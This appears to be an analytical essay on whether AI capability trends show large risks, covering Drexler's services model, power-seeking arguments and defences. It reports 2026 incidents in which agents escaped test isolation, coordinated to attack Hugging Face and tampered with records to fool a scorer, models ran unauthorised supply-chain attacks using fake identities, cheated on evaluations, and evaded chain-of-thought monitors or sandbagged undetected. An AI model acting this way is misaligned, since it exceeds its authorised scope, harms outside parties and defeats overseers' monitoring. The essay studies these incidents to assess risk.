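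The reflex robot, however, is a poor model of the agents that companies sell now. To complete a task that takes a person a week, a system has to find methods that nobody programmed. Current agents are therefore well past the weak end of Grace's range in how inventively they pursue a goal, but the goal usually still comes from the user and lasts only as long as the task.

### Intelligence without a general agent

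Drexler describes a future in which AI exceeds human ability at almost everything and no general agent is necessary. AI in this future consists of services that perform bounded tasks. Each service takes a request, uses limited resources and stops when it has delivered the result. A translation service would benefit from superhuman knowledge of history, psychology and engineering. But if its developers optimised it for quality and efficiency, it would use that knowledge only to translate and would have no use for long-term plans.

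The services are general as a group because they include services that develop new ones when someone needs a system that doesn't exist yet. AI will speed up every task that people do, including the tasks that make up AI research, so progress doesn't require an agent that improves itself. Drexler concludes that general-purpose agents would add little of value, though he expects people to build agents for particular tasks, as one class of product among many.

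He also responds to the argument from competition, saying that competitive pressure gives people little reason to hand over *strategic* decisions to AI. This seems plausible, because the harm from human delay depends on the decision. Waiting a minute for approval ruins a high-frequency trade, but a board loses very little by taking a week to consider an excellent five-year plan.

Critics reply that the services will turn into agents, because a system that can split a problem into parts and work through them without supervision is more useful than one that waits after every step. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* adds that people who have the components can probably build agents from them with the same methods. The post also quotes a later disclaimer in which Drexler says he assumes that concerns about agents are important and doesn't mean to dismiss them. His proposal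 is partly a recommendation, and a recommendation doesn't fail just because somebody could ignore it.

Drexler's account has a mixed record as a forecast. Developers have mostly built a few very general models rather than many specialised systems. But people use these models much as he described, for requested tasks that have a budget and an end.

Aguirre makes a related point by dividing AGI into three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence. Developers can build a system with some of these without the others. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is extremely capable but narrow. A chatbot may be general but need constant supervision. Aguirre thinks people could get most of the benefits of AI from powerful tools that never combine high levels of all three, and he urges governments to stop companies from building systems that do.

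Writing in March 2025, he observed that autonomy still lagged behind the other two properties and that companies were working hard to change this. Time horizons have lengthened greatly since then. This supports his claim that autonomy can develop separately, since it lagged and then rose quickly when companies concentrated on it. It also shows that this possibility matters little by itself, because the properties will stay separate only if someone has both the power and the motive to prevent their combination.

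Aguirre also disputes the common claim that AI can't have goals of its own. He says that examples of AI with such goals are easy to produce, and that people see few in popular models because developers train these goals out, though they could just as easily train them in. If he is right, a forecast that AI systems will have stable goals depends on how companies will train them, which capability scores don't measure.

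### The attack on Hugging Face

The most detailed evidence about unprompted goals comes from an accident in July 2026. OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve hidden data as proof. The agents escaped OpenAI's control and attacked Hugging Face, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' actions and written reasoning.

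METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that some of the tasks were impossible because of unintended faults in the test. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Within hours they had found a general way to produce the right answer to any task. But they wrongly believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the answer, so they looked for ways to fool it. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

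Nobody had asked the agents to contact one another, organise research into cheating or break into another company's computers. Their reasoning shows they recognised that the attack was outside their assignment. This is very clear evidence that current systems choose ambitious intermediate goals unprompted and can pursue them for days.

It is less clear whether the agents had goals of their own. A reader of Ajeya Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) suggests that "rogue agency" may be the wrong description, because the agents may just have been trying very hard to complete the task. Several findings fit this explanation. The agents were trying to get passing scores, and one of the main coordinators seemed to give up on the attack after its helpers found no connection with the software it was supposed to break into, though its run may simply have ended. Greenblatt (2026), in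 his own summary of the *Brief independent investigation*, adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They tampered with records of their actions to fool the scorer.

Other findings don't fit so well. Cotra, one of the METR investigators, was surprised by how much the agents helped one another. Some risked failing their own tasks so that the group could learn something, and agents often worked on shared projects that brought them no particular benefit. An agent that cared only about its own task would have used the group's discoveries and contributed nothing. But some of the agents that made these sacrifices gave up little. One agent recruiting volunteers pointed out that the recipient had already spoiled its own chance of passing and so had nothing to lose. The agents may also have imitated human teamwork, which would have been common in their training text. Still,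 METR reports that the agents were generally inclined to help "peers", which nobody had assigned as a goal.

Many of these agents had concluded that they couldn't break in through the specified weakness, as assigned, and had replaced that goal with getting a passing score. "Overzealous" isn't quite the right word for the rest of their behaviour either, because an overzealous agent would have kept trying to do the assigned task.

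Training could easily produce this substitution, since it rewards whatever the scorer accepts. Christiano rejects Soares's argument, but he too thinks it likely that trained systems will end up wanting reward. If the agents' desire for passing scores persists across tasks, they have a stable goal, even though each instruction appears to give them a new one. OpenAI has said that agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May, which suggests that at least some of the behaviour wasn't limited to this test.

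To find out whether the agents have stable goals, researchers would have to look for the same tendencies in other situations. They could check whether the agents help their peers when nobody is scoring them, or look for a scorer when the user only wants a letter translated. METR's investigation didn't cover whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. The investigators couldn't run further tests on the main model involved, and they had to rely for much of the reading on AI systems they describe as often unreliable. The incident is therefore strong evidence of unprompted intermediate goals, but only suggestive evidence of stable goals.

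The attack is also weak evidence that capability was the cause. Cotra contrasts it with the cheating known from six months earlier, when single agents edited tests or opened files they weren't supposed to see. The change is striking, but the later agents were also more numerous and could communicate. Most of the activity came from an internal model that OpenAI calls "highly persistent", while GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5%. Persistence may have mattered as much as skill, but we can't compare the models properly without knowing how many agents ran on each.

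The incident is a problem for Drexler's proposal too. Each agent had a bounded task and a limited budget, and OpenAI had tried to isolate it from the others, which is close to what he recommends. He could fairly reply that the isolation failed and that developers should enforce such limits better. But the agents worked together to get around the limits, so giving an agent a bounded task doesn't guarantee that it will stay within those bounds.

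### The curve, the incentives and the training

Companies' demand for automation would make AI more agent-like in practice even if capability stopped rising tomorrow. They would still connect existing models to more tools, let them run for longer and require less human approval.

Suppose capability kept rising but companies sold only systems that answer questions and stop. The models would learn more about strategy and power, and they could probably act well if someone connected them to the right tools. But they wouldn't carry out long tasks, and their developers would have little reason to train them for persistence. Benchmark scores could rise for years while few new agents came into use.

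The curve is therefore the main reason to expect systems to carry out longer tasks, and commercial demand is the main reason to think the curve will continue. The curve also gives some reason to expect systems to choose intermediate goals unprompted, because long tasks require such goals, but a stronger reason is training that rewards success regardless of how the system achieved it. Whether systems will have stable goals across situations depends on what training instils and, for systems that might one day rewrite themselves, on coherence arguments, and the curve gives almost no reason to expect it.

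*The basic case for doom* gave a 60% chance that superintelligent AI would be agent-like. That now looks too low if "agent-like" means able to carry out long tasks by itself. But even another ten doublings of the time horizon would be a poor reason to raise the figure if the term means having lasting goals of its own.

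## Do capability trends show that the risks are large?

Even if the trend argument succeeds and very intelligent, agent-like systems will exist, concluding that the risks are large still requires premise 6, that such systems would be dangerous unless people take special measures. That premise depends on three conditions. The systems must have goals whose pursuit would do great harm. They must have the opportunity to act on those goals, which takes access to things like money, computers, laboratories or helpful people. And people must fail to notice in time or fail to stop them.

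Capability scores are some evidence about a system's opportunity to cause harm, since a more capable system can do more with whatever access it has. They contain almost no information about its goals, and they don't measure how capable people are of containing it.

### A calculation with three factors

In a forum post, one writer gave rough probabilities for three steps, assuming in each case that people develop transformative AI. This means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

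- People build goal-directed superhuman systems: 98%.
- If they do, the systems' values would lead to human extinction if realised: 7%.
- The systems would be able to realise those values: 83%.

Multiplying the three gives the probability of extinction:

0.98 × 0.07 × 0.83 ≈ 0.057

or about 6%. If the trend argument proved beyond doubt that people will build such systems, the 98% would become 100%, and the result would rise from 5.7% to 5.8%. The figure for fatal values makes a much larger difference.

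| Chance that the values would be fatal | Result if the systems are 98% likely | Result if they are certain |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 7% | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| 20% | 16.3% | 16.6% |
| 50% | 40.7% | 41.5% |
| 90% | 73.2% | 74.7% |

The result is the product of the three probabilities. Raising the 98% to 100% would increase the result by about a fiftieth, and raising the 83% to 100% would increase it by about a fifth. Raising the 7% to 100% would multiply it by about fourteen. Even if a capability trend raised both the 98% and the 83% to 100%, the result would be only 7%.

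These figures illustrate the argument's structure and are not measurements. The writer asks readers not to take them seriously, and nobody has an experiment that could show whether the 7% should be 1% or 70%.

The trend matters more to someone who doubts that transformative AI is coming. A person who gives it a 30% chance would put the risk at 1.7%, and a successful trend argument would more than triple that. *The basic case for doom* started from similar doubts, which is why certainty about the systems raised its total from 6% to 21%. But nobody's estimate can rise above 5.8% unless they also change their mind about the systems' values or power.

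The writer chose a low figure for fatal values partly because language models seem to absorb a good deal of human thinking, including value judgements, from text. One reader replied with a thought experiment in which people breed octopuses for generations to read and predict human writing. These octopuses end up far more human-like than wild ones, but the reader thought it would still be scary if they became smarter than us and people started trusting them with important systems. The disagreement is about what training does to a system's values, not how capable the system will be, so a capability curve can't settle it.

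### The case from power-seeking

In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) survey the philosophical arguments for catastrophic risk. They organise the best-known one, about power-seeking, around four questions.

- Why would AI systems seek power? Some subgoals, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown, help with a wide variety of final goals. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. A system that only wants to prove theorems could still use money to hire assistants or rent computers.
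- Why would they get it? They might be far more capable than people at tasks that bring power, they might be very numerous because software is cheap to copy, or people might hand power to them because they are useful, as when an army lets AI control its drones.
- Why would that be catastrophic? The systems might compete with people for resources, or disempower them to prevent interference.
- Why would anyone deploy such systems? Some people won't believe in the danger, competition rewards haste, and a system might appear safe during development and become dangerous afterwards.

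Developers can't easily foresee what training will produce, so they could cause a catastrophe even though they decide what they build and a catastrophe would be bad for business. In a boat-racing game, developers mistakenly rewarded a system for collecting points, and it steered in circles to collect them forever instead of finishing the race. In a game with monsters, the reward was fine, but the system learned to collect shields and went on collecting them when there were no monsters, a habit that made sense only in training.

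These examples show that training can produce something other than what was intended, but the result needn't be disastrous. Grace observes that people's values also differ, so some difference from one's own values must be tolerable. She also thinks that machine learning makes different mistakes from a person who lists human values and forgets one. For example, programs that generate pictures of faces almost never leave out the nose. She makes an exception for a system that understands its situation and pretends to have the right values, because its real values could be almost anything.

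Grace also doubts that seeking power is worthwhile for most goals. She gives the example of her own wish for romance, which taking over the universe would be an absurd way to pursue because it is so hard. She also imagines a future in which AI systems try to increase Amazon's market share while staying broadly within the law. People buy huge amounts of goods, but killing everyone never looks like the best strategy.

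We can make this more exact with a simple model. Suppose that a system can achieve a fraction v of its goal by ordinary means, and that a grab for power would achieve all of it with probability q and none of it otherwise. The system does better by grabbing power only if

q > v

A system that can get 95% of what it wants by doing its job needs a better than 95% chance of success to gain by trying something else, but that threshold falls to 10% if doing its job gets it only 10% of what it wants.

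This suggests that greater capability could raise the risk without changing a system's goals. As systems improve, q rises, and a system could start to seek power because doing so had become practical. But v rises too, since a better system also achieves more by ordinary means. The model also leaves out systems that object to harming people. So we can't tell from theory alone whether more capable systems will misbehave more, and we have to look at how they behave.

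### Does misbehaviour rise with capability?

A system's propensity is what it tends to do, as opposed to what it is able to do. Its capabilities can grow without its propensity for harm growing too. The two might still rise together, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has found some evidence that they do.

AISI ran security tests in a simulation and counted how often OpenAI's models carried out supply-chain attacks on software outside the scope of the test. These attacks put malicious code into software that other people's programs rely on. GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply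 chain*, Astra invented identities, sent in harmless contributions first and posted supportive comments from other fake accounts to get its code accepted.

The newest model did worst, but the rise from 6.3% to 29.2% compares only two models, which is too few to establish a trend. GPT-5.5 adds a third, but all three come from OpenAI, and AISI gave them only one kind of test. The models also differ in many ways besides capability, such as their training data and rewards, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

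The rate of completed attacks also mixes propensity with skill:

P(completed attack) = P(attempt) × P(success given an attempt)

Suppose that Sol and Astra both attempted an attack in 40% of runs, and that Sol succeeded in 16% of its attempts and Astra in 73%. Sol would then complete attacks in about 6% of runs and Astra in about 29%, and the entire increase would come from skill. But AISI reports that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often than the older models, so skill is probably not the whole explanation.

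The test conditions were also unusual. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity, and it says the test's main limitation is that the model may have noticed it was in a simulation. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which neither older model ever did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Some attacks in another version of the test are harder to excuse, because AISI's instructions explicitly restricted the model to a list of local systems and Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets.

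OpenAI's own tests point in the opposite direction.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI: completed supply-chain attacks in simulation | 0% | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| OpenAI: going beyond the authorised target on hard or impossible tasks | not given | 48% | 0% |
| OpenAI: flags for more serious misbehaviour on over 54,000 internal coding tasks | not given | baseline | about half of Sol's |

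OpenAI based the test in the middle row on what it had learnt from the attack on Hugging Face. Both sets of results could be correct, because a company can train a model out of a failure it has studied and still leave it prone to others. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a similar warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Socket complains that the launch announcement left out the less flattering independent results, though the system card includes them.

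Other evidence suggests that propensity varies a lot between models. AISI found in July 2026 that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat in its cybersecurity evaluations, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). In a separate incident, agents that AISI was testing took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. (These are counts and not rates, since a single run can contain several actions and the models may not have had equal numbers of runs.)

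AISI's findings have become more worrying. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that, as of December 2025, AISI had seen early signs of capabilities linked to autonomy, but only under tightly controlled conditions, and that none of the models it tested had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. Seven months later, AISI was finding widespread cheating. More capable models probably explain part of this change, but longer tasks also give a model more chances to misbehave, and AISI may have become better at detecting misbehaviour.

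GPT-6.1 Astra is further evidence that newer models don't automatically behave better. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI shelved the model's planned October release because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI did release a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so it evidently thought that one was fit for release. To plot how the propensity to misbehave changes with capability, researchers would need to run the same test on many models from several developers, counting attempts and successes separately. Nobody has published such a plot. The results so far show that greater capability doesn't ensure good behaviour, but they don't establish whether it makes behaviour worse.

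### Intelligence, power and slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to be transformative over decades, as electricity was, with people remaining in control. A new method first has to become a useful product, and organisations then have to change how they work. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners had redesigned the buildings and jobs around them. Safety rules and ordinary caution make adoption slowest where mistakes have serious consequences. In their view, the property that matters for risk is power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, and a system has only as much power as people and circumstances allow.

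Grace supports the distinction between intelligence and power by comparing Alice, a Stone Age genius who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average American today who can get drinks from overseas. Bob's advantage comes from the accumulated work of a whole society. A little extra intelligence also doesn't replace a large organisation. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann, a famously brilliant mathematician, working on it. Grace concludes that we shouldn't expect a system somewhat smarter than a person to suddenly have better weapons than a civilisation. Its power would depend partly on whether people let it own property, hold a job or give orders.

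This is a good argument against a single system taking over soon after it passes the human level. It is a weaker argument against a takeover by many copies, which are more like a society than a lone genius, and Grace guesses that AI would be better than people at absorbing written knowledge and coordinating. She replies elsewhere that humans will have AI tools too, so AI agents should be compared with people who use those tools. If the tools are nearly as good as the agents, the agents gain their advantage slowly and people have more time to respond.

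Adoption has also been quick by some measures. At least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI has spread faster than the personal computer did. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly answer that asking a chatbot for a recipe is not the same as letting it run a power station. A better reply to them than the adoption figures is that a criminal gang, unlike a hospital, has no regulators, insurers or patients to give it a reason to wait.

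AISI's hardest cybersecurity test shows both AI models' capability and the gap between capability and power. The test, Zero Energy, simulates a company's protected network with no deliberately planted way in. In results published in December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of its completed runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that a typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15 hours and cost $168.

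Yet no person or AI was watching the simulated network for intruders. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and one of Windows' main protections was turned off for technical reasons. A configuration error also let the models start with more access than AISI had intended. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI's explanation that a real attacker would also have to get into the network first and evade or outpace its defenders.

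Peter Haigh of the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre likewise warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. For organisations with weak defences, then, the gap between capability and power may be quite small.

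### Defences improve too

A forecast of danger based on capability alone assumes that defences stand still. Suppose, for illustration, that AI's ability to do damage doubles every a months and that the strength of defences doubles every d months. After t months, the ratio of damage to defence has changed by a factor of

2^(t/a − t/d)

If a is four months, the ratio doubles every year when d is six months, stays the same when d is four, and halves every year when d is three. Capability trends help estimate a, but the danger depends equally on d, for which there is no comparable data series.

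There is some evidence that d isn't hopelessly long. AISI's testers look for universal jailbreaks, which are general methods for getting around a model's safety rules. The time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, a roughly 40-fold increase, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. OpenAI reports progress against prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a web page or document to hijack the model that reads it. In its tests, the share of these attacks that succeeded fell from 3.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.2% with GPT-6 Astra.

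AI may also help to fix its own faults. In a study Anthropic published in August 2026, AI systems that carry out research themselves reduced ten alignment failures. If this works generally, more capable models would speed up alignment research along with everything else, and the capability trend would be partly a reason for optimism.

None of this is complete protection. AISI found a way to bypass the safeguards of every system it tested, though some took hours. It is also easier to reduce known failures than to find undiscovered ones. AISI's own methods draw on past incidents, and it calls spotting failures that no earlier model has shown an "urgent and open technical question".

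Checking whether alignment has improved may be getting harder. Developers often monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra controls this text better than its predecessor and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers asked it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got acts of sabotage past the company's monitors. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. A falling rate of misbehaviour in tests could therefore mean that models behave better, or that they have learnt to recognise when they are being monitored. OpenAI's monitoring results come largely from cases where testers told the model to hide, so they show that it can deceive monitors but not that it tends to.

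Total harm can also rise while behaviour per task improves. If the rate of serious misbehaviour halves while the number of tasks triples, the number of incidents rises by half. Defences have to reduce the rate as fast as the use of AI grows just to keep the number of incidents constant.

### Institutions adapt, but they need time

In the Mythos 5 incident, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer noticed and refused, according to AISI's account in Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and both leading companies paused some of their training in 2026. In each case, people responded to a problem before it became a disaster.

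Grace generalises the point by applying the argument for AI risk to corporations. Corporations pursue goals, nobody knows how to give them exactly the goals that society wants, and together they can do far more than any individual. By the same reasoning, they should have taken control of the future and ruined it. Instead they cause real problems that people mostly keep in check. Defenders of the argument can reply that corporations consist of people, who can refuse orders or talk to journalists. As Grace says, the argument for AI risk then has to include such differences, because intelligence and goals aren't enough.

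The difference in speed may matter most. A company can start ten thousand copies of an AI agent in an afternoon, but it needs years to hire ten thousand people. Courts, regulators and security teams developed to deal with opponents who move at a human pace. Haigh's advice after the Zero Energy results included fixing vulnerabilities "within hours, not days". He acknowledged that none of his advice was new, which is a little worrying because it implies that many organisations had not followed it when it was less urgent.

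AISI had expected Zero Energy to remain useful for months, but the models got through it as soon as AISI tested them, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. In the simulated supply-chain attacks, the reviewer approved Astra's code, whereas the real maintainer rejected the other agent.

Institutions mostly learn from failures, so adaptation works best when early failures are visible and small. The incidents of 2026 were both and led to tighter controls within weeks. But Bales and colleagues worry about a system that behaves well throughout development and gives no warning. Nobody can tell from the incidents so far how likely this is, because a system that successfully hid its aims would not have caused one.

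Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* argues that the odds in a conflict between people and AI depend on the society as well as on the AI's capability. An advanced AI in seventeenth-century London could do very little, because there would be no networks to break into and no computers to rent. A modern society offers far more openings, but people have a good deal of control over these and can close some of them. The essay suggests that making society resilient might even be easier than aligning AI.

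### When a modest probability is enough

These objections leave a large probability of catastrophe unproven, but a small one can still justify precautions, just as people buy fire insurance though very few expect a fire. Suppose that the forum writer's 5.7% is right and that some measure would reduce it by a tenth. With eight billion lives at stake, the measure would save about 46 million lives on average. If the true probability is a hundred times smaller, it would still save more than 450,000.

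According to Bales and colleagues, many theorists think an AI catastrophe is unlikely but want to understand and reduce even a small chance of one. Their example is Carlsmith, although he put the probability of a catastrophe by 2070 at more than 10%, which is not very small. Others, including Thorstad, question whether the risk is large enough to deserve even that much attention.

The reply is sound, but it changes the claim. "The risks are large" can mean that catastrophe is likely, or that its probability multiplied by its severity is large. If the probability is 1%, the claim can be true only in the second sense, and even then we need some reason to believe the 1% estimate. If we count everyone who might live in the future, the multiplication can justify almost any expense against almost any imaginable danger, and most people rightly distrust arguments that justify so much.

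The downsides of acting matter too. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, while governments that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The precautionary argument is therefore strongest for measures that would be useful whatever one thinks about superintelligence. Tested backups and better-protected administrator accounts, for example, are worth having against human criminals. Justifying a permanent halt to AI development would take a much better estimate of the risk, because people would also lose the benefits the technology could bring to medicine and science.

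### Harm without agents

People can use AI to do harm even if it has no harmful goals of its own, though much of the doubt about inferring large risks from capability trends concerns whether it will have such goals. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, had no aims and no understanding of politics. The people who made it chose the target and did the planning. A model that could design such weapons on request would be dangerous even if it stopped after every answer and had no goals of its own.

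*The bone-simple case for AI X-risk* argued along these lines from the history of nuclear and biological weapons, and there is now more direct evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025, after testing could not rule out that they might help novices develop biological weapons. They also cite security analyses by AI companies indicating that criminals and state-associated groups already use AI in cyberattacks. In late November 2026, an AI-assisted attack hit the British government department that pays benefits. On the fifth day, millions of claimants still couldn't use many of its online services, according to TRT Haber. The government had not said who was responsible.

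The capability trend is much better evidence of risk from misuse than of risk from rebellious AI. Some people already have harmful goals, so the argument for misuse risk doesn't depend on the 7%. It depends on such people getting access to a sufficiently capable model and on defences failing. More capable models make success more likely for anyone who has access, though how much more is uncertain. AISI's Zero Energy test, for instance, did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Misuse is more likely to cause harm on the scale of a paralysed government department than on the scale of extinction, with biological weapons as the most worrying exception.

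Some harm can also occur without malice. Bengio and colleagues list effects on jobs and on people's autonomy among the risks of AI. If thousands of employers each replace some of their junior staff with software, a generation may struggle to find a first job, even if every system works as intended.
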